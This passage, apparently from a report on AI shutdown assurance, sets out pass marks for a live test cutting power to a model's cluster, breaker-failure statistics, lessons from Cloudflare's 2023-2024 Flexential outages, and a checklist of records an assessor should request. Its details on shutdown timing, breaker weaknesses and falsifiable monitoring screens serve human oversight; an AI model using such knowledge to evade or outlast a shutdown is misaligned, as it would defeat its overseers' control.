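Electricians should record how each breaker performs the first time they operate it in a test. EC&M reports that breakers are often sluggish for the first operation or two after a long rest, so a technician who works the handle a few times before the official test will hide the fault it is meant to find. If one breaker sticks, electricians also need to check the others of the same make and age.

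For the live cut of 30 blocks, the pass marks could be as follows.

| Stage | What to measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Time from losing the monitors to a person answering the alarm call | 5 minutes |
| Decision | Time from that call to a verified order, or a recorded refusal | 10 minutes |
| Stop | Time from the order until the last of the 60 breakers opens | 20 minutes by hand, with every breaker opening at the first attempt |
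| Confirmation | Meters on all 60 feeds, a test request to the model, and the storage records | No load, no answer and no attempt to read the weights for 30 minutes |
| Restart | An attempt by one company alone, then an authorised restart | The first fails; the second starts with a single block |

Detection and decision together fit within the 15-minute grace period suggested earlier for lost monitoring. The test also fails if any of the other 70 blocks loses power. If 20 minutes is too slow for the model, the owner needs motorised breakers and has to test the motors too.

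*From the Cluster to the Circuit*, an Equinix blog post by Frazão and Arnaud, describes a product that feeds the building's power and cooling readings into NVIDIA's cluster software. This could greatly speed up detection, because staff would see building and cluster data on one screen. For confirmation, though, the landlord should read the meters directly, since an intruder in the cluster software could alter what the screen shows.

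A test in which all 200 breakers open doesn't show that the next shutdown will work. If each breaker had a 1.5% chance of sticking, all 200 would still open in about one test in 20, so the test can't comfortably rule out a rate that high. At that rate, at least one breaker would very likely stick in the next full shutdown. Showing that the chance is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 openings without a failure. A shutdown plan therefore needs a further step for any breaker that sticks, however good the test record.

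### Cloudflare before and after testing

Cloudflare's second outage comes closest to a before-and-after measurement of such preparation. After the failure of November 2023, the company let the executive who had led the response reassign any engineer to help make its systems able to withstand another one. It moved its configuration databases to a design that switches sites automatically, added spare capacity, and tested the switch every week. In February 2024 it cut off the Flexential building as a test. This exposed a flaw in how the company delivered logs from Portland, but a backup in Amsterdam took over and customers noticed nothing.

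On 26 March 2024 the same building lost all power to Cloudflare's equipment.

| | November 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Main control plane services | Down for at least six hours | Working again in 7 minutes |
| Restarting the building's servers | About 72 hours | About 10 hours |
| Delivering logs to customers | Stopped | Continued |

The analytics platform, which Cloudflare had not finished moving, was out until later that day. Prince and colleagues were writing about their own company's success, and the tests were not the only reason for it. The extra capacity and more than a year of database work clearly mattered too. Still, the February exercise found a fault and gave engineers time to fix it before March.

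The outage reportedly happened because Flexential had set the breakers in four switchboards to trip at too low a current. When one or more tripped, the rest followed, and both the main and backup power paths went down. Nobody knew how long the settings had been wrong. This was a common-cause failure that turned equipment off. Checking the settings under full load on one feed might have caught the error.

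Cloudflare was practising keeping its services running, not shutting them down. A company whose failover performs better in tests has a greater need to test that it can turn failover off.

### What an assessor should ask to see

A site manager's assurance that the breakers work is weak evidence, even when sincere. For each question below, a record should exist if the site can do what its owner says.

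| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| Is the aim to remove most of the computing, or every copy? | A written target, with the number of blocks that may stay on |
| Does the list of power sources match the building? | The electrical drawing, checked on a walk through the site, including rack batteries and any shared spare block |
| Did every breaker open at the first attempt? | Dated results for each breaker over the past year, including failures and repairs |
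| Did the test use the real method? | The procedure, showing whether staff tested the button, coil and motor or only the handle |
| What could disable both layers at once? | Makes, ages, maintenance crews, trip supplies and control computers for each |
| Can the night shift verify and carry out an order? | The log of the last unannounced call, including the false one |
| Does a halted job stay halted? | Scheduler and storage records covering at least 30 minutes after a test, with automatic recovery switched on |
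| Who confirmed the stop? | Meter readings with times, kept by someone outside the cluster |
| How often has the power gone off by mistake? | Records of accidental trips and EPO presses, and the latest check of breaker settings |
| Could an attacker use the controls? | The list of accounts that can switch off servers or breakers, and the dates of the latest updates |
| Can one company restart the model alone? | The record of a test in which it tried and failed |
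| What has changed since the last live test? | The change log for power, network and recovery software |

If a record is missing, the assessor can ask for a demonstration. Opening one feed on one block takes a few minutes and doesn't interrupt anyone's work. A manager who refuses probably doubts that the equipment would pass.
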